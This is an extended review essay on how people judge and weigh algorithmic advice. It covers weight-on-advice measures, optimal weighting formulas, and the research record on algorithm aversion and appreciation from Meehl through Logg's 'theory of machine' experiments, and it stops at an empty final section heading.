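# Theory of Machine: How People Model an Algorithm's Reasoning, and Whether Understanding It Improves Their Trust

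## The question, and how reliance on advice is measured

"Theory of machine" is the researcher Jennifer Logg's term for people's beliefs about how an algorithm's judgment differs from a person's. These beliefs concern what information the algorithm uses, how it processes that information, and what its output is worth. In several experiments in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), participants saw a photograph of a stranger who weighed 164 pounds and guessed his weight. They then saw an estimate attributed to an algorithm and could revise their guess. Suppose a woman guesses 143 pounds and the algorithm's estimate is 163. She does not know how the algorithm works or how often it has been right, so how far she moves towards 163 depends on what she believes about algorithms and about her own ability to judge weight.

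Researchers who study theory of machine ask what a person believes about an algorithm, how much weight she gives its estimate, and whether better beliefs would lead her to a better weight. People often explain AI systems to users in the hope that they would. Testing this requires a way to measure the weight she gives the estimate and a standard for judging whether one weight is better than another.

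### Estimate, advice, revised estimate

The photograph task follows the judge-advisor system, a design that Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. The participant is the "judge", and the source of the second opinion is the "advisor". The judge commits to an estimate, sees the advice, and then gives a final estimate, often with a small payment for accuracy. Researchers need the first estimate to measure the effect of the advice. If the woman had seen the 163 at the outset, nobody could tell whether a final answer of 152 reflected the advice or her own judgment.

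With both estimates on record, researchers compute the weight on advice (WOA), the share of the distance to the advice that the judge has covered:

WOA = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the woman moves from 143 to 152, her WOA is (152 − 143) / (163 − 143) = 9/20, or 0.45. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1. In the first experiment of Logg and colleagues, the average WOA was 0.45 among people who read that the 163 came from an algorithm and 0.30 among people who read that it came from other participants. Both groups saw the same number, so the gap reflects how people responded to the label. Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it is labeled as coming from an algorithm than when it is labeled as coming from a person. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgment over an algorithm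 that is at least as accurate, especially after seeing the algorithm err.

The ratio can fall below 0 or above 1. A judge who moves away from the advice, from 143 to 138, scores −0.25, and one who overshoots to 173 scores 1.5. Such cases are rare, perhaps under 5% by an estimate that *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) takes from Bonaccio and Dalal's 2006 review. Researchers commonly reset these scores to 0 or 1, as Logg and colleagues did, but then a judge who moved away from the advice looks the same as one who ignored it. The ratio can also mislead when the first estimate is close to the advice. A judge who goes from 162 to 165 has barely changed her mind but scores 3, and one whose first guess was exactly 163 has no score because the denominator is zero. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information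 sampling*, argue for replacing such ratios with regression weights, which come from fitting a statistical model to many judgments at once.

An average WOA can also mislead about what individuals do. A group average of 0.45 could come from everyone moving a little under halfway toward the advice, or from 45% of people adopting it and 55% ignoring it. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) cites four experiments by Soll and Larrick in which judges chose either their own estimate or the advice in close to half of all cases, and split the difference evenly in only about a fifth. If people mostly choose one or the other, a label that raises the average may be changing how many people adopt the advice rather than how far each person moves toward it.

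A single fraction is also not enough when there is more than one advisor. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people forecast figures for a city's services, in some rounds with one recommendation from an employer's AI system and another from a personal AI assistant. In those rounds, participants split the weight three ways, giving some to each AI and keeping roughly a third for their own first judgment.

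People with one advisor usually give their own estimate more weight than the advice. Bonaccio and Dalal put the typical WOA at 0.2 to 0.3, and a 2023 meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, also reported in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, put it at 0.39. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting and usually treat it as an error, reasoning that two equally good guessers should average their estimates. That rule is sound for two strangers from the same pool, but an algorithm comes from outside that pool, so the right weight for its advice could be almost any value.

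### How much weight the advice should get

Whether 0.45 is too much or too little depends on how wrong the woman and the algorithm usually are. Let σh be the typical error (the standard deviation) of her estimates over many photographs, and σa that of the algorithm's. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors. It is zero if her mistakes have nothing to do with the algorithm's, and positive if the same photographs mislead both, as a bulky coat might. Assume for now that neither runs systematically high or low. If she gives the advice a weight of w, her final estimate is (1 − w) times her first estimate plus w times the advice, and the variance of its error is

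V(w) = (1 − w)²σh² + w²σa² + 2w(1 − w)ρσhσa

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, start from the same expression for a pair of forecasts. Plotted against w it is a U-shaped curve, and the best weight lies at the bottom, where the slope is zero:

−2(1 − w)σh² + 2wσa² + 2(1 − 2w)ρσhσa = 0

Collecting the terms in w gives

w* = (σh² − ρσhσa) / (σh² + σa² − 2ρσhσa)

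The result is older than most research on advice. The 2022 review *Forecast combinations* credits it to Bates and Granger's 1969 work on how best to combine two forecasts. When the errors are independent (ρ = 0), the formula simplifies to σh² / (σh² + σa²), so the less accurate the woman is compared with the algorithm, the further she should move toward its forecast.

Suppose her typical error is 20 pounds. The table gives the best weight for algorithms of different quality, and the typical error of her final estimate if she uses that weight or if she always uses 0.45.

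| Algorithm's typical error | Correlation of errors | Best weight | Her error at the best weight | Her error at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lb | 0 | 0.80 | 8.9 lb | 11.9 lb |
| 20 lb | 0 | 0.50 | 14.1 lb | 14.2 lb |
| 30 lb | 0 | 0.31 | 16.6 lb | 17.4 lb |
| 10 lb | 0.5 | 1.00 | 10.0 lb | 13.8 lb |
| 30 lb | 0.5 | 0.14 | 19.6 lb | 21.3 lb |

A WOA of 0.45 is far too low for the 10-pound algorithm (under-reliance) and too high for the 30-pound one (over-reliance). A claim that people "over-weight" machine advice is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the right weight. Comparing advice labelled as an algorithm's with advice labelled as a person's can show that people give the algorithm more weight, but they may still be giving both too little.

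Some wrong weights also hurt accuracy more than others. If the errors are independent, a weight of 0.45 adds almost nothing to the woman's typical error when the algorithm is as good as she is, and less than a pound with the 30-pound algorithm, because error rises slowly near the best weight and faster further from it. If she gave the 30-pound algorithm a weight of 0.80, which is right for the 10-pound one, her typical error would rise to about 24 pounds, worse than if she had never seen the advice.

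When the two parties' errors are correlated, the best weight shifts towards whichever party is more accurate, since a second opinion that repeats one's own mistakes adds little. At ρ = 0.5 the woman should rely entirely on the 10-pound algorithm, while giving the 30-pound one a weight of 0.45 leaves her worse off than having no advice. According to Claeskens and colleagues, the best weight stays between 0 and 1 only while the correlation is smaller than the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger, which is 10/20 for the 10-pound algorithm. Errors may be shared whenever an algorithm learns from human judgments or, like the one in the photograph task, averages them.

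The best weight of 0.80 also assumes that neither party is biased. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) divide an estimate into the truth, a random error and a constant bias, and averaging several estimates reliably shrinks only the random error. Suppose the woman is unbiased and her errors are independent of the algorithm's, but the 10-pound algorithm also overestimates by 15 pounds on every photograph without her knowing. Its average squared error is then 10² + 15² = 325, and the best weight on its advice drops from 0.80 to 400/725, or 0.55.

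All of these weights are best on average over many photographs, but not necessarily for any one of them. The man weighed 164 pounds, so in hindsight the woman should have moved all the way to the advice of 163 and a pound beyond it. She could not have known that, and an experimenter who scores her against a single piece of advice is measuring luck. It is fairer to judge her by whether the weight she gave the advice suits the algorithm's record on similar cases.

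She has to guess at the record, though, and her guess depends on her theory of machine. In the model that Liu and Sinchaisri use, a person weights each source by its *perceived* precision, which amounts to using the formula for independent errors with believed errors in place of real ones. A woman who thinks her own typical error is 20 pounds and the algorithm's is 22 will therefore give the algorithm a weight of 0.45. If the algorithm's true figure is 10, and she learns this and acts on it, she will raise the weight to 0.80 and her final estimates will improve. The third question is whether people actually do this. They could fail to take in what they learn about the algorithm, or take it in and still stick to their first guess. Researchers can't tell which happened from WOA alone, so a study of theory of machine has to measure beliefs separately.

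Mistaken beliefs about one's own accuracy do the same damage. Bednarik and Schultze worked out what happens when a judge gets the ratio between the advisor's error variance and her own wrong. If the two are equally good, but she thinks the advisor's variance is three times hers, she gives the advice a weight of 0.25, which is within the range that Bonaccio and Dalal called typical. With errors of 20 pounds each, her final error is 15.8 pounds, compared with 14.1 for a plain average. Forecasters call the same problem the forecast combination puzzle. Weights estimated from data often do worse than equal weights because, as Claeskens and colleagues show, the uncertainty in the weights adds to the error of the result. So a somewhat better idea of how an algorithm works need not produce better estimates, unless it is good enough for the resulting weights to beat a plain average.

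### Trust, reliance and understanding

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on advice, and WOA measures it for numerical estimates. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers keep the same three stages but count how often people change their minds. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile, chose between two predictions about the person and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation and decided again. In such tasks, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. For numerical estimates, over-reliance means giving advice more weight than its accuracy warrants, and under-reliance means giving it less.

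Trust is an attitude towards the source. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define it as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but have no alternative. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor measure of what people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, conclude that trust ratings do not show whether users follow an AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

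Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do. Lee and See describe failures in both directions. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Trust has to be calibrated from case to case as well as overall. Suppose half the photographs show people standing and half show people sitting, and the weight-guessing algorithm's typical error is 10 pounds for those standing and 30 for those sitting. If the woman's typical error is 20 pounds in both cases, and her errors are independent of the algorithm's, she should give its estimate a weight of 0.80 for standing people and 0.31 for sitting people. If she uses 0.55 throughout, her average weight is almost exactly right, but she relies on the algorithm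 too little for every standing person and too much for every sitting person. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Knowing something about how the algorithm works might provide resolution, whereas knowing only that it is good in general will not. This is the most promising reason to think that understanding could help.

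A black box is a system whose inner workings its user cannot see or cannot follow. The algorithm in the photograph task was a black box only because the experimenters did not show it; it was a simple average that anyone could have followed. A large neural network can remain a black box even to someone who can see all its parameters. Logg modelled the term "theory of machine" on theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict from these what they will do. If the woman were told that the 163 was a friend's guess, she could ask herself what the friend had noticed, or whether he tends to flatter. How far people reason this way about an algorithm is a separate question.

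Understanding also comes in two forms, which need separate measures. Subjective understanding is how well a person feels she understands a process, as reported on a rating scale. Objective understanding is how well she does on a test, such as predicting what the algorithm will output for the next photograph. A one-sentence explanation may raise subjective understanding a good deal without improving the test score. People can overestimate how well they understand human decisions, too. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge trace patients' reluctance to use medical AI partly to the sense that algorithms are hard to understand and partly to patients' illusion that they understand how doctors decide.

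## Trust in algorithms before the term existed, 1954–2016

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were better at predicting outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. Another psychologist, Robyn Dawes, later gathered evidence that linear models, which add up a few weighted pieces of information, beat experts at clinical diagnosis and at predicting graduate students' success. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) recounts this history and cites a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies, in which formulas outperformed people by 10% on average. An expert who took these results seriously would usually have given a formula's forecast more weight than their own.

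By most accounts, experts resisted the findings in Meehl's book. Logg and colleagues trace the first scholarly mention of this resistance to the book's discussion section, which describes experts reacting with scepticism. Other scholars told similar stories, which became received wisdom over the decades. But these stories were weak evidence about people in general, because a clinician who hears that a formula can do part of her job has more at stake than someone checking a weather forecast.

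Meehl, Dawes and others also proposed explanations, which Dietvorst and colleagues list. According to these explanations, people thought that formulas could not incorporate qualitative information, treat individuals as individuals or learn from experience, and people who hoped for perfect forecasts would not accept a formula that was sure to make some errors. These explanations amount to a theory of machine that scholars attributed to the experts, mostly without measuring it. One exception was a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, which found that people with expertise in a subject relied less on a formula and did worse as a result.

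### Deference to expert systems

Some of the first experiments found the opposite. They used expert systems, programs that give specialist advice, typically by applying if-then rules. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, found that 84 participants considered such systems more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. Participants also thought a problem was easier when the advice was labelled as coming from an expert system and written as if-then rules. So the appearance of a mechanical process could change people's impression of a problem, even though it was no evidence that the advice was good.

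*User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (Dijkstra, 1999) describes a later experiment in which all the advice under study was wrong. Of the participants, 36 agreed with the expert system every time and 35 disagreed at least once. Those who always agreed reported less mental effort, found the cases easier and remembered less about them. Dijkstra interpreted this using the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion in which people either think through an argument or rely on cues such as who is making it. He thought the 36 hardly studied the advice and trusted its source instead. However, the participants' own answers determined which group they were in, so it is also possible that people who found the cases easy saw no reason to look closely.

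Logg and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people can still prefer algorithms after seeing them err. That seems too strong, because people who barely read the advice had little chance of recognising its errors.

### High expectations and visible errors

Mary Dzindolet, a psychologist at Cameron University in Oklahoma, and her colleagues studied what happens when people find out about a machine's mistakes. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked at about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base, for three-quarters of a second each. Around half the slides contained a camouflaged soldier, and the students had to say which. They had help from a "contrast detector", a computer routine that supposedly scanned each slide for contrasts suggesting a human being.

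Before starting, some students estimated how many mistakes the detector would make over 200 slides. The researchers had told them it was not perfect, but on average they guessed only 14 errors, or about 93% correct. Students who expected help from a previous participant guessed 46, or 77% correct. Neither group had seen its aid at work, so the gap reflects what the students already believed about machines and people.

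These high expectations did not make the students rely on the machine. In one set of studies, they recorded their own answer to each slide before seeing the detector's. At the end, they chose whether to use their own answers or the detector's on ten random slides, with cafeteria coupons as a reward for correct answers. Among those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own. In one of the experiments, nearly a quarter of participants said they relied on themselves because they trusted the aid less. Others thought it fairer to earn a reward through their own performance, so refusing good advice need not reflect a belief about the adviser. Participants cited fairness more often when the aid was a person (44%) than when it was a machine (17%).

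When the detector's answer came first, students had an error rate of 0.27 on slides where the detector was wrong and 0.13 where it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues interpreted this as the opposite problem, more over-reliance than under-reliance. But such a gap would appear whenever people give good advice any weight. Someone who always followed a detector that was right 90% of the time would be wrong on every slide where it erred and on no others, and would still get 90% of the slides right. The comparison shows that the detector influenced the students, but not whether it influenced them too much.

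In 2002 Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues published three experiments with nearly 275 students that compared automated aids with human ones. The students spoke more favourably of the automated aids but were more likely to neglect them than the human ones. The researchers explained this mismatch with a "perfect automation schema", an expectation that machines rarely fail. People with this expectation find a machine's errors surprising and memorable, while they expect a person to make some.

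*Credibility and Computing Technology* claims that users generally want to trust computers but lose that trust, "often forever", when a system gives them wrong information. But in experiments by Lee and Moray in the early 1990s, failures rarely changed how participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. Participants could operate each of the plant's three subsystems by hand or automatically, and one subsystem failed periodically. Their choices depended on how capable they thought the automation was compared with themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues built their framework around this comparison, which they called perceived utility.

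*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) then tested whether an explanation could prevent the loss of trust. Students in the soldier task again considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even if it was reliable, unless they had learned why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

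This is early evidence that people can understand a machine without trusting it appropriately. The explanation kept people from dismissing a good aid after a few mistakes, but it had the same effect with poor aids. People who know why a detector might err still don't know how often it will, so they can excuse common mistakes as well as rare ones.

### Performance, process and purpose

In a 2004 review of research on trust in automation and trust between people, Lee and See traced trust to beliefs about a system's performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation) and its purpose (why its designers built it and whether the present use matches their intent). Explaining why a detector makes mistakes mainly tells people about its process. To rely on it the right amount, they also need to know about its performance.

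Logg's later division into input, process and output partly overlaps with Lee and See's scheme. Both include process, and beliefs about an output's worth are close to beliefs about performance. Logg treats input separately, so her scheme can describe someone who thinks an algorithm calculates well but lacks the relevant facts. She also asks how the algorithm differs from a human judge, while Lee and See start from the characteristics of the system itself.

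Purpose has no obvious counterpart in Logg's scheme. This hardly matters for an algorithm that guesses strangers' weights, but more so for a shop's recommendation system, which may predict very well what a customer will buy and still put the shop's interests ahead of hers.

Lee and See also thought trust was most important when a system's complexity makes it impractical to understand completely. On this view, trust partly replaces understanding, and a person can have well-calibrated trust in a machine she cannot explain if she has good evidence of its performance.

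### What Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found

Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether seeing an algorithm err makes people abandon it, even for a worse forecaster. In their first study, participants played MBA admissions officers. They saw real past applicants' test scores, work experience and other details, and predicted each applicant's final percentile rank in the class. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same kind of data.

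Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another saw the model's 15 forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result.

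The other studies varied this design. In Study 2, all participants saw both sets of forecasts. In Studies 3a and 3b, the task was to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers, and the model had a much larger advantage. In Study 4, participants chose between the model and another participant.

| Study | Task | Participants | Model's rival | Model's average error | Human average error |
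|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MBA applicants | 361 | Oneself | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |
| 2 | MBA applicants | 206 | Oneself | 22.6 percentiles | 28.6 percentiles |
| 3a | Airline passengers | 410 | Oneself | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks |
| 3b | Airline passengers | 1,036 | Oneself | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks |
| 4 | MBA applicants | 354 | Another participant | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |

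In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Seeing the human forecasts, which were worse, did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human. Of the 741 participants who saw both, 83% saw the model do better. Even those participants were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in Study 3a.

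The participants' beliefs help explain why. In Study 1 they estimated how often the model's forecasts and their own fell within 5 percentiles of the truth. The last row of the table gives the actual rates, calculated from the bonuses each set of forecasts would have earned.

| What participants had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
| Own forecasts only | 48% | 27% |
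| Model's forecasts only | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| *Actual rate* | *18%* | *14%* |

People who had seen only the model's forecasts had the most accurate beliefs about the model. They were also the only group to rank it below themselves, because they had corrected their inflated view of the model but not of their own ability. More accurate beliefs about a machine can therefore lead to a worse decision if beliefs about the alternative stay wrong. However, participants reported these beliefs after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice.

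Beliefs about accuracy did not fully explain people's choices either. Across the studies, people who had seen the model were about equally confident in its forecasts and the human's, yet most of them bet on the human. In Study 2, some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, rather than within 5. This much easier target made them more confident in their own forecasts but not in the model's, and fewer of them chose the model.

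Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants to compare the model with the human forecaster on specific abilities, which comes close to measuring a theory of machine. Participants thought the model was better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, and that humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Some beliefs depended on the task. Participants thought humans were better at detecting exceptions when assessing MBA applicants, but not when ranking states.

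### One finding, cited as another

These experiments concern what happens after people see an algorithm err. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the control groups, who had seen no forecasts, chose the model more often than the human. Later authors nevertheless cited the paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, and one 2017 article cited it as evidence that people trust humans more than computers.

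The original authors' wording probably contributed. They defined algorithm aversion broadly, as choosing human forecasters over superior algorithms, and then studied one cause of it. Their follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, describes the aversion as "especially pronounced" after people see an algorithm err, which suggests a milder dislike beforehand, but their own control groups showed no such dislike. The follow-up also cites other evidence, including a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. However, a firm may not use one for reasons unrelated to aversion.

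Findings conflict partly because researchers compared the algorithm with different alternatives. Logg and colleagues argue that when people choose between an algorithm's judgment and their own, the result mixes distrust of algorithms with overconfidence. Logg later tested this distinction with Dietvorst's materials. When the alternative is a doctor, people may reasonably suspect that the doctor's advice is better. The subject also matters. In several studies people preferred friends' recommendations of books, films or jokes to an algorithm's, and friends may well know more about their taste. Overconfidence cannot explain every result, because in Dietvorst's Study 4 the alternative was another participant, and seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it.

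*A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making* (2020) covers 61 articles from 1950 to 2018 and groups the proposed causes and remedies into five themes, including users' expectations and their freedom to make the decision themselves. It concludes that the field needs to integrate its theories. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) distinguish three uses of the term that other writers conflate. Some researchers apply it when people reject an algorithm that is better than the human alternative, others when nobody knows which is better, and others even when the human is better. Aversion is clearly a mistake only in the first case.

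In a talk published by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, a researcher proposes a simpler reconciliation based on people's experience with an algorithm. Before people see it perform, they rely on their beliefs about it, which are often favourable except in matters of taste or morality. Afterwards, they keep using it if it is often nearly perfect. That would explain why people are happy with calculators and weather forecasts but abandon the optimal blackjack strategy, which still loses about as many hands as it wins.

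The proposal accounts well for Dzindolet's students, who expected the aid to be nearly perfect and saw it make mistakes. It accounts less well for Study 3b. Participants in that study who had seen only the model's forecasts expected it to rank about 15 of the 50 states exactly right, compared with 30 in the control group, but they expected only 9 from themselves. Even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect, seeing it perform reduced the share who bet on it from 63% to 55%. A wish for perfect answers cannot fully explain why seeing the model perform led more of these people to bet on themselves, since they thought they were less likely to be perfect.

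None of this settles whether showing people how an algorithm works would help. Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that transparency could make people more comfortable with an algorithm or make it obvious that the algorithm would sometimes be wrong. Nine years later, Sunstein and Gaffe still listed the net effect of interpretability as an open question.

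## Logg's theory of machine, 2017–2022

Jennifer Logg studied how people treat advice from an algorithm they have not yet seen succeed or fail. She first reported results in a Harvard Business School working paper, *Theory of Machine* (Logg, 2017), which describes eight experiments. In the early ones, participants gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's than to advice labelled as other people's. Participants who were overconfident in their own knowledge relied on algorithms less, and national security experts relied on them less than laypeople did.

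In two of the experiments, participants preferred an algorithm's advice to ordinary people's for objective decisions, but preferred people's advice for subjective ones. When an expert was also available, they preferred the expert to the algorithm for both types of decision.

In their 2019 article, Logg and colleagues compared algorithms with people much like the participants rather than with experts, partly because nobody has established how much weight a single expert's advice deserves. They mention a preference for experts only as a possibility for future research.

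### Input, process and output

In the 2019 article, Logg and colleagues also define theory of machine as what laypeople believe about "how algorithmic and human judgment differ in their input, process, and output". Logg later developed the idea into a framework in *The Psychology of Big Data* (Logg, 2021), a chapter for a 2022 American Psychological Association handbook. She describes process more precisely in *Office Hours*, an interview from the McDonough School of Business at Georgetown University, where she teaches, as how a person and an algorithm would each use the same information.

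The word "same" separates beliefs about an algorithm's input from beliefs about its process, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a woman is forecasting a song's position in the charts and expects an algorithm to do better. She may think it has streaming figures that she lacks, which is a belief about input, or that it has only the chart history she has but reads it more consistently, which is a belief about process. Either belief would lead her to trust the output, but she could keep only the second if she learned that the algorithm had no streaming figures.

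Logg relied on this distinction in a December 2019 talk, according to a summary by NSI (2019). She objected to the phrase "algorithmic bias" because biased output often comes from biased input data. She argued that people who blame the algorithm overlook the data and tend to go back to human judgment, which is less accurate. But bias can also enter through the process, because designers choose what an algorithm predicts and which errors matter most. Logg's broader point, that critics should direct their anger at the people making the decisions, applies to those choices too.

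Logg's definition always compares an algorithm with a person. *Lay Theories About Artificial Versus Artificial Intelligence* argues that researchers should also study how people think algorithms differ from one another. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* calls this extension "Theory of Machine 2.0" and points out that users compare AI systems in everyday life. A general belief about "algorithms" would not explain why someone might trust a route planner completely and a chatbot hardly at all.

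Logg and colleagues measured few of these beliefs directly in 2019. They mostly changed the label on a piece of advice and recorded how people used it, which they said only began to explore theory of machine. They did ask 226 people, including 77 MBA students, to define "algorithm". A research assistant classified 42% of the answers as mathematics, an equation or a calculation, 26% as a step-by-step procedure, and 14% as logic or a formula. The remaining 18% were other definitions, which often mentioned computers.

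The researchers concluded that most participants knew what an algorithm was. That is reasonable if it means they could define the word, but two people who both write "a set of equations" may still disagree about whether equations can estimate a man's weight from a photograph.

### The same advice under two labels

All the advice in the first three experiments was an average of earlier participants' answers. Since averaging is a simple algorithm, Logg and colleagues could truthfully attribute the same number to either people or an algorithm. The table shows the weight on advice (WOA) in these experiments and two later ones.

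| Task | Participants | Human source, as described | WOA, algorithm | WOA, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a man in a photograph | 202 | Average of past participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Chart position of songs | 215 | 275 other participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Weight, repeated with students | 102 | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |
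| Another visual estimate | 671 | One person from a pool of 314 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

In the song experiment, participants saw a graph of each song's past positions on the *Billboard* Hot 100 and forecast its next one. In the attraction experiment, they read a description of "Mike" or "Julia" and saw a photograph of a possible date. They then predicted, on scales from 1 to 100, how attractive and funny Mike or Julia would find this person and how much they would enjoy dinner together.

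The label changed average WOA by 0.10 to 0.16 in every case, but individuals varied far more. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of WOA was 0.37 in the algorithm group and 0.35 in the human group, so many people who saw the human label gave the advice more weight than many who saw the algorithm label.

The attraction result seems to conflict with Logg's 2017 finding that people prefer human advice on subjective matters. One possible explanation is that participants were predicting a stranger's taste rather than expressing their own. The 48 people giving advice did not know Mike either, and advice from a friend of his might have fared better against the algorithm's.

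In the weight experiment, people in the algorithm group read that the algorithm had run calculations on past participants' estimates, so both groups knew that the advice came from other people's guesses. In the song experiment, the algorithm group read only that "an algorithm" had estimated the position, and they could have imagined that it used sales data. Yet the gap between the groups was almost the same in both experiments, at 0.15 and 0.16. This suggests that participants did not favour algorithms only because they imagined better data, although the two tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion.

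Participants' apparent preference for algorithms may also come partly from underestimating how accurate an average is. They gave the average of past participants a weight of 0.30, while students in the repeat gave a single participant 0.35. These were different groups of people, but neither showed any sign of realising that a crowd's average deserves much more weight than one stranger's guess. Participants gave the same average more weight when it was described as coming from an algorithm.

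Researchers in the field did not expect these results. Logg and colleagues showed the materials of the attraction experiment to 119 of them, recruited mainly through the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, and asked them to predict the outcome. More accurate predictions improved their chance of winning a $100 bonus. On average, they predicted that participants would give people's advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but participants had given it about 0.12 less. Senior researchers' predictions were no more accurate than graduate students'.

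Companies seem to have made a similar assumption. *Do People Trust Algorithms More Than Companies Realize?* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2018), a *Harvard Business Review* piece, describes firms that hide their algorithms or make them seem human. The clothing service Stitch Fix, for example, used both algorithms and stylists to choose clothes but included a personal note from a stylist with every shipment.

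### When the alternative is one's own judgment

In the repeat of the weight experiment, a third group of students chose whether to hear from the algorithm or another participant, and 39 of 52 chose the algorithm. Logg and colleagues then tested whether people would also choose an algorithm over themselves. They borrowed the airline-passenger task from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey and asked 403 people whose estimate should determine their bonus. Participants had not yet seen any estimates or feedback.

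When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% of people chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm (3.80 and 3.72 on the researchers' scale), but people were less confident in another participant's estimate (2.53) than in their own (2.86). The groups therefore differed mainly in their opinion of the human, which supports the argument that earlier studies had counted overconfidence as distrust of algorithms.

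Participants in this experiment also read that experienced transportation analysts had developed the algorithm and that it was "a sophisticated model". The 88% therefore reflects responses to an algorithm with good credentials, whereas participants in the song experiment knew nothing about theirs.

The last main experiment tested whether people who make forecasts for a living respond differently. Logg and colleagues recruited 70 US national security professionals and 301 laypeople. Both groups estimated the man's weight and the probability of each of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric vehicles in 2016, a North American or European government imposing sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of that year, and the United Kingdom formally starting to leave the European Union before July 2017.

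Laypeople again gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals, who are sometimes described as averse to algorithms, gave little weight to advice from either source, so it is more accurate to call them averse to advice. The two groups differed in more than expertise. For instance, 67 of the 70 professionals were men, compared with about half of the laypeople.

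The researchers concluded that the professionals' stubbornness made them less accurate. They scored the three forecasts with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. Professionals and laypeople were about equally accurate with human advice, but laypeople were more accurate with the algorithm's advice.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it rests on only three events, and one different outcome could have changed the result. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on Brexit, but 1.55 on the cyber sanctions, which it rated only 12% likely and which the United States imposed on 29 December 2016. Anyone who moved down towards 12% on that question made their forecast worse. It is well established that the professionals in this sample gave little weight to advice, but not that this made their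 forecasts less accurate.

### How far the preference extends

Later reviews confirm that people's preferences depend on the setting. *AI aversion or appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, concludes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personalised treatment. If either condition fails, they prefer humans. When both hold, the preference for AI averages 0.27 standard deviations. MIT Sloan gives forecasting a product's sales and dating a painting as examples of tasks that meet both conditions.

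Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed two decades of experiments on consumers and found a small average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that consumers' resistance varies with the context, is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Their result is compatible with the first meta-analysis, because that meta-analysis's figure describes only situations that favour AI, while theirs averages over many kinds of situation.

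In a 2024 working paper, Logg and Rachel Schlund propose that part of the conflict comes from the type of question, arguing that people use algorithmic advice more consistently when they make real judgments than when they imagine a hypothetical case. That fits the 2019 experiments, in which participants made actual estimates, often with a prize for accuracy. In *Increasing Algorithm Appreciation*, Leitao and Logg (2023) registered a study of whether people are less averse to algorithms when they can choose who or what advises them.

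### How much weight the algorithm deserved

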